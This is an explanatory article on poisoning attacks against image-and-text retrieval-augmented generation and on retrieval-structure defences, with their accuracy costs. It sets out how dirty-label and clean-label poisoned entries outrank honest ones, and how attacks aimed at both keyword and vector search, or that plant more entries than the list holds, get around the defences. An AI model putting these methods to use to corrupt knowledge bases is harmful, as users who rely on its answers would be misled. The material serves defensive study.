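# Defending image-and-text retrieval against poisoned entries by changing how retrieval is structured, and what it costs in answer quality

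## How image-and-text retrieval works and how a poisoned entry changes the answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system retrieves material from an external knowledge base, and a model uses it to answer the user's question. The knowledge base might hold encyclopedia articles, product listings or a news archive. Developers use RAG because a model's training stops at some date and because models tend to make things up when they lack a fact. In multimodal RAG, the knowledge base holds images as well as text, and a user can ask about a picture.

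Many knowledge bases take in material from the open web or from outside contributors, so someone who adds a few false items may be able to change the answers that other people get. Researchers call this attack knowledge poisoning. One group of defences changes how the system retrieves items. The system may search with only part of the query, run two searches, discard items whose image and text disagree, or compare several answers that it produced separately. Each of these changes can also make answers worse when nobody is attacking. Much of the evidence on this trade-off comes from one experiment in *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

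### From a photograph to an answer

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user uploads a photograph of a Boeing 707 and asks, "Who is the developer of this aircraft?" The question could apply to any aircraft, and the photograph doesn't show who developed this one, so the system searches with the image and the question as a joint query.

The system searches a collection of entries, each pairing an image with a text. For the aircraft question, a useful entry would contain another picture of a 707 and an encyclopedia passage that names Boeing as the developer. Liu and colleagues took their questions and entries from two public datasets built on Wikipedia. InfoSeek contains questions about images whose answers require outside knowledge, like the one about the aircraft. OVEN focuses more on recognising what is in the picture.

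To compare a query with an entry, the retriever uses an encoder, a neural network that turns each image or text into an embedding. An embedding is a list of several hundred numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training makes the arrows for related things point in similar directions. The retriever in this experiment is built on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions, so the arrow for a photograph of a 707 points roughly the same way as the arrow for the words "a Boeing 707". The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If every arrow has length one, the cosine equals the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in the two lists.

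The query has an image and a text, and so has the entry, which makes for several similarities where a ranking needs a single score. Liu and colleagues used a retriever called CLIP-SF (the letters stand for score fusion) that Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed in *UniIR*, a project to train one retriever for many kinds of search. The fusion is about as simple as it could be. As *Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (2025) describes it, the method adds the image embedding and the text embedding. Write I and T for the embeddings of the user's image and question, and I′ and T′ for those of an entry's image and text. The query becomes I + T, the entry becomes I′ + T′, and the joint score is the dot product of the two sums:

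(I + T) · (I′ + T′) = I·I′ + T·T′ + I·T′ + T·I′

The four terms compare photograph with photograph, question with text, photograph with text, and question with photograph. Wei and colleagues allow a separate weight on each embedding but set all the weights to 1 by default, so each term counts equally. They also tried using extra network layers to blend image and text into one embedding, but plain addition did better. When both the query and the entry combined an image with text, CLIP-SF placed a correct entry among its first five results 52.4% of the time, compared with 46.3% for the blended version.

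None of the four terms compares the entry's image with the entry's own text, so a false description of the image does not by itself lower the entry's sum.

The retriever scores every entry and passes the k highest-scoring ones to the answering model, a vision-language model that can process both images and text. Liu and colleagues set k to 3, so the answering model receives the user's photograph, the question and three entries. If those entries are accurate and relevant, it answers "Boeing".

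### What a poisoned entry has to achieve

A poisoned entry is one that an attacker added or altered so that the retriever selects it and the model gives a false answer. For the aircraft question, it would be an image paired with text naming the wrong company as the developer. To work, the entry must outrank enough honest entries to reach the top k, and the answering model must then use its false text rather than an honest entry beside it or what the model learned in training.

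Liu and colleagues tested dirty-label poison, which pairs the user's own query image with a false text, and clean-label poison, which pairs a false text with an image that appears to fit it.

A dirty-label poisoned entry ranks high under the joint score because its image is identical to the user's, which gives the photograph-to-photograph term its maximum value. The table shows this with invented numbers, in which the poisoned entry has no other advantage over an honest one.

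| Comparison | Honest entry | Dirty-label entry |
|---|---|---|
| User's photograph and entry's image | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Question and entry's text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| User's photograph and entry's text | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Question and entry's image | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Joint score | 1.80 | 2.00 |

An attacker who uses dirty-label poison must already have the picture that the user will upload. That is plausible for a widely copied press photograph of a 707, but much less so for a snapshot someone took at an airfield this morning. Clean-label poison does not require the identical picture, and a person browsing the knowledge base is less likely to notice it because its image and text appear to match.

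*Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two conditions separately in a simpler system, which takes a question in words, retrieves one image and answers from that image alone. The poison is an altered picture with no false text attached. With a store of 30,000 everyday photographs, the weakest of three image retrievers returned the poisoned picture for 66.75% of questions. When given the poisoned picture directly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave the attacker's answer 70.1% of the time. The product of these two rates is 46.8%, close to the 47.2% that was the lowest success rate measured for GPT-5.4 when the whole system was run with these retrievers. At least in this system, the two conditions seem to be almost independent, so a defence that halves the chance of meeting either one should roughly halve the number of successful attacks.

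### Three measures

Liu and colleagues report three quantities that recur in research on these defences. The poison share, which they abbreviate ASR-R, is the fraction of retrieved entries that are poisoned. The attack success rate, ASR-G, is the fraction of attacked questions that get the attacker's chosen answer. Clean accuracy is the fraction of questions that the system answers correctly when the knowledge base contains no poisoned entries. Accuracy under attack is the fraction it answers correctly after the attacker has added entries, so it does not show how much a defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

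The poison share is the fraction of retrieved entries that are poisoned, though its name suggests a rate of successful attacks. If the retriever returns k entries for a question and p of them are poisoned, the share for that question is p/k, and ASR-R is the average over all questions. With k = 3 and five poisoned entries in the knowledge base, all three retrieved entries can be poisoned, so the share can reach 1.00. With only one poisoned entry left, the share cannot exceed one third however well that entry ranks, and Liu and colleagues report 0.33 for that case.

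Every question may still come with one false entry after a fall from 1.00 to 0.33, so the fall does not mean that two thirds of the questions have become safe. Whether one false entry is enough to change the answer depends on the second condition, and Liang and colleagues have some evidence that it often is. They took 180 cases in which the poisoned picture ranked first and compared answers from that picture alone with answers from the top three pictures, which lowered the poison share from 1 to one third. Average attack success over six models fell only from 70.6% to 63.1%. However, the two added pictures came from a general photograph collection and would seldom have shown the subject of the question. Two accurate entries that both named Boeing would presumably make the attack less likely to succeed.

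Papers also define these abbreviations differently. Liang and colleagues use ASR-R for the percentage of questions on which the retriever returns the poisoned picture, which equals the poison share only because their system retrieves a single item. They calculate ASR-G on the assumption that the poisoned picture has already been retrieved. Liang and colleagues' figure for the whole system corresponds to the attack success rate in Liu and colleagues.

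### What happens without a defence

Liu and colleagues built a knowledge base of 481,782 entries from InfoSeek. For each attacked question, the attacker added five poisoned entries, about one in 96,000. Averaged over eight answering models, clean-label poison produced the attacker's chosen answer on 90% of the questions and dirty-label poison on 98%. Accuracy fell from 94% before the attack to 6% with clean-label poison and 2% with dirty-label poison.

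With clean-label poison, about 4% of the answers were neither correct nor the one the attacker had planted. With dirty-label poison, there were no such answers. In both cases, the planted answer was far more common than the correct one. The size of the knowledge base offered no protection, because an entry competes only with the few others that resemble the query. Half a million entries on unrelated subjects do not lower the ranking of a false entry about a 707.

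These results come from 50 questions per dataset, so one question changes a model's score by 0.02. The questions were also favourable for the retriever. Liu and colleagues report that it found the right entry for all of them before the attack (a recall of 1.00). In tests by Wei and colleagues, CLIP-SF put a correct entry in its first five results for 48.9% of InfoSeek questions and 67.6% of OVEN questions. At those rates, it would almost never succeed on all 50 questions if they were drawn at random. The starting accuracy of 0.94 therefore applies to questions where retrieval already works, and a deployed system would start lower. This probably matters less for the attack itself, since the false entries beat the correct ones even on these questions.

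The eight models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the models now in use are far more capable. It would be reasonable to hope that they are also harder to fool. The *Vis-Poison* results speak against relying on that, although they concern a different kind of poison. Liang and colleagues tested six newer models, among them GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and across the whole system a single altered picture produced the attacker's answer for between 40% and 65% of questions in stores of 30,000 images. They also picked out the questions that each model could answer correctly with no retrieval at all. On those, the poisoned picture still brought out the attacker's answer 62.4% of the time on average, so having learned the fact in training was weak protection. The rates are somewhat flattering to the attacker, because the researchers counted only altered pictures that had first passed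 an automatic check that they supported the false answer, 4,416 out of 6,046 attempts. (Liang and colleagues cite the experiment of Liu and colleagues under a newer title, *MRAG-Corrupter*.)

Other work shows that a false text is not always enough. In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) studied a system in which users ask in words and the retriever matches the question against the images in the knowledge base. As a side test, they inserted false texts without tailoring the images. When the false text came with a blank or unrelated image, the retriever never selected the entry, as one would expect if it ignores the entry's text when ranking. When the false text came with the original image, the retriever selected the entry 43% of the time, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 4.8% of questions, so most of the selected entries failed to change the answer.

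A different retriever changes the picture. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, also left the images untouched and changed only the captions, as might happen on a shopping site or in a news archive where staff control the pictures but many people can edit the descriptions. Their retriever scores both parts of an entry. With q for the embedding of the question, its score is

α (q·I′) + (1 − α) (q·T′)

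where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the image counts. At α = 1 the text drops out of the ranking, which is the situation in the system of Ha and colleagues. At any lower value, a false text can raise its own entry's rank. One false caption per question was enough for success rates of up to 91% on one set of questions and 66% on another. Edemacu and Shokri used two older answering models, BLIP-2 and LLaVA, which got at most 60% of the questions right before any attack, and they counted a success whenever the model's answer appeared in the false caption. That is a looser test than matching one chosen answer, so the 91% does not belong on the same scale as the 0.90 and 0.98 from Liu and colleagues. It does show that the failure of false text in *MM-PoisonRAG* owed a good deal to how that system ranked its entries.

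CLIP-SF is closer to the second design. Its score has four terms, of which two use the entry's text and two use its image, so an attacker can raise the entry's rank through either. Two of the four terms also use the user's photograph, and the other two use the question. Searching with only the photograph or only the question weakens the attack.

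## Searching with only the image or only the text

Liu and colleagues call these two defences image-pair retrieval and text-pair retrieval. In image-pair retrieval the system searches with only the user's photograph, and in text-pair retrieval it searches with only the user's question. Neither defence tests whether an entry's image and text belong together, although the names suggest otherwise. The term "single-modality retrieval" covers both defences and is harder to misread.

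Let D stand for the honest entries and P for the poisoned ones. The definitions in *Poisoned-MRAG* then come to:

image only: R = Retrieve(photograph, D ∪ P, k)

text only: R = Retrieve(question, D ∪ P, k)

The retriever treats the missing half of the query as empty. In the joint score, (I + T) · (I′ + T′), this deletes either T or I:

image-only score = I · (I′ + T′) = I·I′ + I·T′

text-only score = T · (I′ + T′) = T·T′ + T·I′

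The answering model still receives both the photograph and the question, so only the lookup changes.

### Why half a query weakens the poison

The attacker designs a poisoned entry to score well on all four terms together. If most of its lead over the honest entries comes from terms the search no longer counts, it drops out of the top three.

In the invented numbers used earlier, the dirty-label entry's whole lead came from comparing photograph with photograph. An image-only search preserves all of that lead, scoring the dirty-label entry 1.30 and the honest entry 1.10. A text-only search removes it, because both entries score 0.70.

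In the actual experiments, the false texts also repeat the user's question, so poisoned entries keep some advantage in a text-only search. That advantage seems smaller than the one from the identical photograph. When Liu and colleagues left the question's wording out of the dirty-label entries, those entries still made up 75% of the retrieved entries on InfoSeek and 92% on OVEN under the joint search.

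A clean-label entry's advantage is split more evenly between its image and its text. The image differs from the user's photograph, but the attacker has altered it so that the entry's image and text together score high against the combined photograph and question. Searching with only the photograph or only the question should therefore remove only part of that advantage.

### The experiment with 20 questions

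Liu and colleagues picked 20 questions at random from each dataset, with the condition that no two had the same wording. The numbers of poisoned and retrieved entries per question were again five and three. These are the results on InfoSeek:

| Search | Clean-label poison share | Clean-label attack success | Dirty-label poison share | Dirty-label attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
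| Photograph and question | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Photograph only | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Question only | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

As expected, dirty-label poison remains almost as effective when the system searches with only the photograph, but it is much less effective when the system searches with the question.

Searching with only the photograph or only the question loses most of the correct answers. With no attack, the joint search led to 19 correct answers out of 20, the photograph-only search to 7 and the question-only search to 3. The defence worked best when the question-only search faced dirty-label poison. It prevented 12 of the 20 planted answers, but the same search lost 16 correct answers when there was no attack. In all four combinations of search and poison, the number of correct answers lost was greater than the number of planted answers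 prevented. With so few questions, a difference of two or three answers means little, but the losses of 12 and 16 are far larger.

On OVEN, the question-only search cut attack success to about 0.20 for both kinds of poison, the lowest rate of any of these searches, but clean accuracy fell to nearly zero. The drop in attack success hardly counts as protection, because a search that finds almost nothing about the subject of a photograph will seldom find the poisoned entries about it either.

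The InfoSeek figures also show that entries keep both their image and their text when the query loses one, which the definitions leave open. If the photograph-only search had compared only pictures, all five dirty-label entries would have had a perfect score, and the poison share would have been 1.00 unless the knowledge base held other copies of the same picture. It was 0.93, so a few genuine entries probably ranked above poisoned ones because of their texts. The question-only results also suggest that entries keep both parts. Liu and colleagues used the same false texts for both kinds of poison, yet clean-label entries took 57% of the places and dirty-label entries 30%, so the images must account for the difference. A likely reason is that the altered clean-label image is somewhat similar to the question's wording, while an ordinary photograph of an aircraft is not.

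In three of the four combinations, the attack success rate is higher than the poison share. With dirty-label poison and the question-only search, for example, 18 of the 60 retrieved entries were poisoned, and these produced 8 planted answers. The other entries were probably about different subjects and so didn't contradict the false ones. Correct entries do seem to help. When Liu and colleagues had the joint search return more entries than the attacker had planted, clean-label attack success dropped sharply. A search with only the image or only the text seldom retrieves these correct entries, which makes the system's answers worse under attack as well as in normal use.

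A real system would probably get less protection than the table shows, because Liu and colleagues designed their poison for the joint search. An attacker who knew that the system searched with the question alone could aim the entry at the wording, without needing the user's photograph. Such poison does badly under the joint search. When Liu and colleagues tried an older attack made for text-only systems, with pictures not matched to the user's photograph, it took only 5% of the retrieved places on InfoSeek. A question-only search doesn't use the photograph, so that mismatch would no longer hold the attack back.

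The other reason is that Liu and colleagues chose questions with different wording, which largely kept poisoned entries planted for one question from turning up under another. A question-only search returns the same three entries to everyone who types the same words, whatever they have photographed. Real users do ask identically worded questions, so a false entry planted for one photograph of a Boeing 707 could reach anyone who asks who developed "this aircraft", including people looking at an Airbus.

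### Why the right entry goes missing

Neither defence removes unpoisoned entries from the knowledge base. The entry that names Boeing is still there, but the system fails to retrieve it.

InfoSeek deliberately includes many questions that, like the one about the aircraft, fit many subjects. In *Can Pre-trained Vision and Language Models Answer Visual Information-Seeking Questions?*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023) describe generating 1.35 million of its questions from templates that refer to the subject only by a category, such as "car". The templates cover 300 kinds of fact and the questions cover 11,481 subjects, so the same wording often recurs with different photographs. If a question fits a hundred aircraft and a search using only the text retrieves three entries, at least 97 of those aircraft have no entry among the results.

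The photograph carries much more information about the subject, but searching with it alone may return a lookalike, such as the Douglas DC-8, another four-engined airliner of the same years. It may also return the wrong passage about the right aircraft. For the InfoSeek collection, Wei and colleagues cut each Wikipedia article into passages of 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and counted only the passage containing the answer as correct. If the passages of the 707 article all carry the same picture, the photograph matches that picture equally well in every passage. The search can then tell the passages apart only by comparing the photograph with their text, and a photograph of an aeroplane gives little indication of whether the user wants to know about its developer or its seating.

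Even a search with both the image and the text can return passages that are about the right subject but don't answer the question. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a user photographs the Titisee, a lake in the Black Forest, and asks where it flows out. CLIP-SF returned five passages about the Titisee, none of which mentioned the outflow. Searching with only the image can only make such misses more common.

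A search with words alone does well when the words name their subject, as we would expect if this explanation is right. Wei and colleagues tested CLIP-SF on WebQA, a set of questions asked without a photograph. Unlike the aircraft question, a WebQA question may name its subject, such as the Hays County Courthouse in San Marcos, Texas. The retriever placed a correct entry among its first five results for 84.7% of questions when the target was a text passage and for 78.7% when it was an image with text. Both rates are far above its 48.9% for InfoSeek's joint queries. The datasets differ in other ways too, but the comparison at least rules out a general weakness in searching by text.

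The evidence on photographs is less clear. Wei and colleagues also ran the original CLIP model, without their extra training, using only the images of the query and the entries. It found a correct entry in the first five for 26.4% of InfoSeek questions and 38.8% of OVEN questions, a little over half the rates of CLIP-SF with the joint query. Some of that gap must come from the training. In preliminary tests, the original model did better with images alone than with images and text together, so adding the question seems to help only after a retriever has been trained to use it.

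### How much the loss depends on the knowledge base

Kim, Tao and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *PixSearch*, without any attack. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to decide when to search and whether to use words, the whole photograph or a cropped part of it. They then restricted it to one kind of search. They tested it on InfoSeek, OVEN and CRAG-MM. The last is a set of questions about photographs, many taken from the wearer's point of view with devices such as smart glasses. The figures are percentages of correct answers. For InfoSeek and OVEN, an answer counted as correct if it loosely matched the expected wording. For CRAG-MM, another model judged the answers.

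| Search | InfoSeek | OVEN | CRAG-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6 | 4.0 | 19.6 |
| User's question only | 21.0 | 5.5 | 18.2 |
| Whole photograph only | 24.6 | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| All kinds | 24.9 | 16.2 | 36.9 |

The question-only search again did worst, and on CRAG-MM it did slightly worse than not searching at all. The photograph-only search lost 0.3 points on InfoSeek and 0.6 on OVEN, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a loss of 60 points on InfoSeek.

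The contrast is partly due to the low scores in this experiment, which left less room for a drop. A fairer measure is how much of the gain from searching remains when only the photograph is used. On InfoSeek, the full system scored 6.3 points higher than no search, and the photograph alone scored 6.0 points higher. On OVEN, the gains were 12.2 and 11.6 points. Liu and colleagues compared their defences only with the joint search, so it is unclear from their figures whether a photograph-only search was still better than no search.

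The main difference is probably the knowledge base. Kim and colleagues matched pictures with pictures, and each picture led to the Wikipedia document about its subject, so a system that recognised the 707 had the article. In the collection Liu and colleagues used, it would still have to find the right 100-token passage. A developer who wants to search by photograph could therefore avoid much of the loss in accuracy by storing whole documents under each picture.

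That design has a drawback that Kim and colleagues did not test. If the match between pictures alone decides the ranking, an entry containing the user's own photograph gets the highest possible score, and a legitimate entry cannot make up the difference with better text. Photograph-only search would therefore probably give dirty-label poison its best chance.

The CRAG-MM results show that searching with the whole photograph can also miss the evidence when the subject is small or off to one side, because the rest of the scene affects what is retrieved. Accuracy with this method was 5.7 points below the full system. Searching only with a crop of the subject raised it to 35.9%, one point below the full system, so a system can drop text queries on these questions with little loss of accuracy if it first finds the right part of the picture.

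Searching with only text did not work, even when Kim and colleagues let the model write its own queries. In principle, it could have turned "this aircraft" into "Boeing 707" before searching. With these queries alone it reached 18.3%, practically the same as with the user's question. The newest models are far better at naming what they see and would presumably gain more from writing their own queries. Earlier results suggest the gain could be large. In a system that Chen and colleagues tested, the recognition step named the right subject for only 22.2% of questions. When they supplied the correct name instead, accuracy on the template questions rose from 19.3% to 52.0%.

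### Questions that need only one half

The questions in these experiments are close to the worst case for a text-only search. Chen and colleagues built InfoSeek partly because models could answer questions in earlier datasets without the image. One of those datasets, ViQuAE, pairs trivia questions with images and includes "Who betrayed him for 30 pieces of silver?", which can be answered from the text alone. Without images or search, PaLM, a large language model from Google, scored 31.5% on ViQuAE and 5.6% on InfoSeek's human-written questions.

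A text-only search should reduce answer quality only slightly where users tend to name what they are asking about. If someone photographs a courthouse and types its full name, the retriever can find the right entry from the text. Questions that say "this" or "it" instead are harder to search for, and people have good reason to write them when they can photograph the thing they mean.

A photograph-only search suits requests to identify something, like "What is the name of this place?" In the OVEN collection, each entry's text consists of a Wikipedia title and the start of the article, so finding the right subject also finds the answer. Some broad questions can still be answered correctly when the search returns a lookalike. Chen and colleagues give the example of which continent a building stands on. A similar church in the same part of the world would give the right continent, although it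 would give the wrong architect. On such questions, models with no knowledge base did better than the retrieval systems that Chen and colleagues tested, so a developer might reasonably skip the search and avoid the risk of poisoned entries.

How common such queries are depends heavily on the dataset. *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026) reports figures for a related task, in which the user supplies a photograph and describes a change, and the system must find a picture that fits. On the CIRR benchmark, 83.6% of queries could be solved with the image or the text alone, and only 6.5% needed both. However, the 83.6% pools the successes of several retrievers, and the best single one solved 64.4%. A query also counted as solved if the right picture appeared in the first ten results, whereas Liu and colleagues passed on only three. On another benchmark,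 LaSCo, 54.5% of queries were not solved under any of the conditions.

To benefit from these easy cases, a system would also have to determine in advance whether to search with each query's image or its text. Neither choice works well for "Who is the developer of this aircraft?", which requires both in some form.

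## Searching twice and merging the results

A system can also search with the photograph and the question separately and keep both sets of results. This is retrieve-then-merge, the third structure that Liu and colleagues tried in *Poisoned-MRAG*. The system searches with the photograph and takes the top three entries, then searches with the question and takes the top three again. It passes all six to the answering model, along with the user's photograph and question:

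R = Retrieve(photograph, D ∪ P, 3) followed by Retrieve(question, D ∪ P, 3)

For the question about the Boeing 707, the first search might find pictures of the aircraft, and the second might find passages about who developed various aircraft. The entry that names Boeing has to rank high in only one of the two searches.

Although the two searches use the same photograph and question as the joint search, they can miss entries that it would find. The joint score is exactly the sum of the two single-search scores:

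(I + T) · (I′ + T′) = I · (I′ + T′) + T · (I′ + T′)

The joint search already merges results in a sense, because it adds each entry's two scores before choosing the top entries. Retrieve-then-merge chooses the top entries from each search first, so if each search keeps three, it loses any entry that comes fourth in both. Suppose the right 707 passage scores 1.10 with the photograph and 0.70 with the question. Three passages about lookalikes each score 1.15 and 0.45, and three about the developers of other aircraft each score 0.60 and 0.80. The joint search ranks the right passage first, with a total of 1.80 against 1.60 for the lookalike passages and 1.40 for the developer passages. Each single search ranks it fourth, so retrieve-then-merge never passes it to the model.

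### Ways to merge two lists

Liu and colleagues put one list of results after the other (concatenation), so a false entry has to rank high in only one search. Other merging rules favour entries that both searches find.

The best known is reciprocal rank fusion, from Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher's *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods* (2009). It ignores the original scores and uses only each entry's position in each list:

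fused score = sum over the lists of 1 / (60 + rank in that list)

The constant 60 stops one list from dominating. First place is worth 1/61, only slightly more than the 1/70 for tenth place, but without the constant it would be worth ten times as much as tenth. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot study and found that the exact value mattered little. An entry missing from a list commonly gets nothing from that list, because its rank there is treated as infinite. *LITTA* (2026), a system that searches document pages with several versions of a question, does this.

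Here is an invented example with two lists of three, where the false entry contains the user's own photograph:

| Entry | Rank by photograph | Rank by question | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry on the 707 | 1 | 2 | 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 |
| Correct entry on the 707 | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |
| Entry on an Airbus | absent | 1 | 1/61 = 0.0164 |
| Entry on the DC-8 | 3 | absent | 1/63 = 0.0159 |

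Concatenation gives the model six items, including two copies of the false entry and two of the correct one. Keeping the top three by fused score gives it the false entry, the correct one and the Airbus. A stricter rule keeps only the entries that both searches found, which are the false entry and the correct one. None of these rules removes the false entry here, because it ranked high in both searches.

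Fusion is more useful against poison that succeeds in only one search, provided the lists are long. If each list has 100 entries, a false entry that comes first in one and is absent from the other scores 1/61. Any entry that both searches place 61st or higher scores more. With lists of three, few honest entries appear twice, and a false entry from one list can still get through.

Both rules also penalise legitimate entries that only one search can find, which would include most of those on InfoSeek. The question-only search led to only 3 correct answers out of 20, so the right entry was probably in both lists for few questions beyond those 3. Keeping only the shared entries would often have left the model with nothing relevant to read. Liu and colleagues did not test either rule.

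### Results on the same 20 questions

For concatenation, the InfoSeek results were as follows:

| Measure | Joint search | Retrieve-then-merge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label poison share | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| Clean-label attack success | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Dirty-label poison share | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Dirty-label attack success | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Merging the results prevented 6 of the 19 planted answers with clean-label poison and 3 of the 20 with dirty-label poison. With no attack, it lost 7 of the 19 correct answers.

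That is a poor trade-off, though better than searching with the photograph alone. The photograph-only search let through 12 clean-label and 17 dirty-label planted answers, compared with 13 and 17 after merging, and it got five fewer questions right without an attack. The question-only search did best against dirty-label poison, with 8 planted answers, but its accuracy was very low to begin with.

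Merging the results gave 12 correct answers, while the two single searches gave 7 and 3. At least two of the 12 must therefore be answers to questions that both single searches got wrong. Perhaps one list helped the model recognise the subject and the other supplied the fact. The extra correct answers may also be due to chance, since a model's answers can vary between runs.

### More false entries than before

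Each search fills three of the six places, so the merged poison share is the average of the two single-search shares. For clean-label poison, that is (0.55 + 0.57) / 2 = 0.56. For dirty-label poison, it is (0.93 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.615, which rounds to the published 0.62. Concatenating the results therefore can't bring the poison share below the lower of the two single-search shares.

On OVEN, Liu and colleagues report that retrieve-then-merge kept the most accuracy of the three structures but also had the highest poison share. The high poison share is puzzling, because an average of two lists' shares can't be higher than both. It could happen if they removed duplicate entries before counting. For example, suppose two lists each contain the same honest entry and two false entries that aren't in the other list. Each list is two thirds false, but the merged list is four fifths false after the duplicate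 is removed. Alternatively, the description may be imprecise.

The share alone also doesn't show how many false entries the model reads, because the list is now twice as long. The table below gives the published InfoSeek shares multiplied by the number of places in the list. The results are averages per question that Liu and colleagues do not report, and they count an entry twice if both searches return it.

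| Entries that the model reads | Joint search, 3 places | Retrieve-then-merge, 6 places |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-label, poisoned | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Clean-label, other | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Dirty-label, poisoned | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Dirty-label, other | 0.0 | 2.3 |

After merging, the model reads slightly more poisoned entries than it did with no defence. Without the repeats the number might be lower, but for dirty-label poison it could not fall below 2.8, the number the photograph search returns by itself, because merging adds other entries without removing the poisoned ones.

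Dilution seems to have done very little against dirty-label poison. The photograph-only search had a poison share of 0.93 and an attack success rate of 0.85. Adding three entries from the question search, about two of them unpoisoned, lowered the share to 0.62 but left the success rate at 0.85. As with the single searches, most of the added entries were probably about other subjects and so did not contradict the false ones.

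### A longer list from the joint search

Retrieve-then-merge both splits the query and doubles the number of entries the model reads. Separating the two effects would require a joint search that returns six entries for the same 20 questions, which Liu and colleagues do not report.

Part of the result can be calculated in advance. The attacker plants five entries per question, so a list of six must include at least one other entry, which limits the poison share to 5/6, or 0.83. With dirty-label poison, the longer list alone would therefore account for at least 0.17 of the 0.38 drop from 1.00 to 0.62. The merged list would still hold fewer false entries than a joint list of the same length, about 3.7 instead of 5. However, the genuine entries in the joint list would be more relevant because they would have matched both the photograph and the question.

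The length of the list could also affect clean accuracy. *IRPAPERS* (Shorten, Skaburskas and colleagues, 2026) tested question answering on 180 questions about scientific papers. A model that read text transcriptions of the pages scored 0.62 with one retrieved page and 0.82 with five, which is higher than the 0.74 it scored when given only the page the question was written from. With page images instead of text, the score rose from 0.40 with one retrieved page to 0.71 with five. Some of the accuracy that retrieve-then-merge kept may therefore come from reading six entries rather than from searching twice.

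The nearest thing to the missing control is a separate test in which Liu and colleagues varied k, the number of entries that the joint search returns, with five poisoned entries per question. Up to k = 5, nearly all the retrieved entries were poisoned, and attack success was about 0.90 for clean-label and 1.00 for dirty-label poison. Once k exceeded five, clean-label success dropped sharply, to around 0.30 with the Claude 3.5 Sonnet model, while dirty-label success stayed above 0.80. With a weaker model, Claude 3 Haiku, clean-label success was still about 0.60. (The appendix assigns the 0.30 and 0.60 to values of k below five. That must be a slip, given the 0.90 in the main results.)

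On these figures, a longer joint list did better than retrieve-then-merge against clean-label poison (around 0.30 compared with 0.65) and about as well against dirty-label poison, though the comparison is rough because the questions were different. The longer list should also reduce accuracy far less. In the main experiment, the joint search had the right entry in its top three for all 50 questions, and lengthening the list cannot remove it. The main drawbacks would be that the model has to process more entries and some risk that irrelevant ones worsen its answers.

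A longer list restores the entries that the poisoned ones pushed out. Planting false entries does not change the order of the genuine ones, so if five are planted, a joint search for eight must include everything that was in the top three before the attack. The model then has to choose between the genuine and false entries. Liu and colleagues think that it can often reject clean-label entries because their images look noticeably different from the genuine ones. A dirty-label entry contains the same image that the user uploaded, so it looks like the best match.

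The attacker's obvious response is to plant more false entries. With ten poisoned entries per question, the poison share and the attack success rate both stayed near 1.00 at every k tested. On OVEN, attack success changed less with k and remained fairly high even with five poisoned entries. A longer list is therefore an easy defence, but it works only while the list is longer than the attacker's supply of false entries, which the defender doesn't know.

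### Combining keyword search with vector search

Combining searches has looked far more effective with text alone. In *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026), the two searches are a vector search, which compares embeddings, and BM25, a long-established keyword formula that scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, with rarer words counting for more. The system rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each query and adds them:

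score = α × vector score + (1 − α) × keyword score

At α = 1 this is a pure vector search.

Thornton ran 50 attacks on a collection of 67,941 items from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents, one carrying harmful instructions and the other linking them to ordinary topics. A gradient-guided program had adjusted their wording step by step to bring the embeddings closer to the target. Thornton counted an attack as retrieved if both documents reached the top five for the target question. This happened in 19 of the 50 attacks with the vector search and in none with the combined search, at any of the three values of α.

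The sum favors entries that do well in both searches, without strictly requiring it. With α = 0.7, a planted document that has a perfect vector score but shares no important words with the question totals 0.70. An honest document with a vector score of 0.85 and a keyword score of 0.50 totals 0.745 and ranks above it. Tuning a document's embedding does not reliably put the right words in it, so a planted document that does well in the vector search can still rank lower because of its keyword score.

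An attacker who knows about both searches can aim at both. Thornton tested this as well, with 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 documents:

| Attack aimed at | Documents | α | Both retrieved | Retrieved and stealthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 67,941 | 1.0 | 38% | 6% |
| Vector search | 67,941 | 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3 | 0% | 0% |
| Both searches | 2,000 | 0.7 | 100% | 20% |
| Both searches | 2,000 | 0.5 | 100% | 36% |
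| Both searches | 2,000 | 0.3 | 100% | 44% |

The last column also requires that the planted documents turn up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions, since documents that appear everywhere are easier to notice. Thornton describes the combined search as making attacks harder, with success going from 38% to between 20% and 44%, but those figures measure different things. The 38% is for retrieval alone, and on that measure the attack on both searches succeeded 100% of the time. With the stealth requirement included, the simpler attack succeeded 6% of the time against the undefended system, so the attack on both searches did better even against the defended one. The smaller sample probably accounts for some of this, because a planted document has fewer rivals among 2,000 documents than among 67,941. It is hard to say how much protection remains without a run of the stronger attack against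 pure vector search on the same sample.

The results also fit poorly with Thornton's advice to set α at 0.5 or below. All three α settings stopped the simpler attack completely, and the stronger attack succeeded least at 0.7. Giving the keyword search more weight helps an attacker who has already supplied the keywords.

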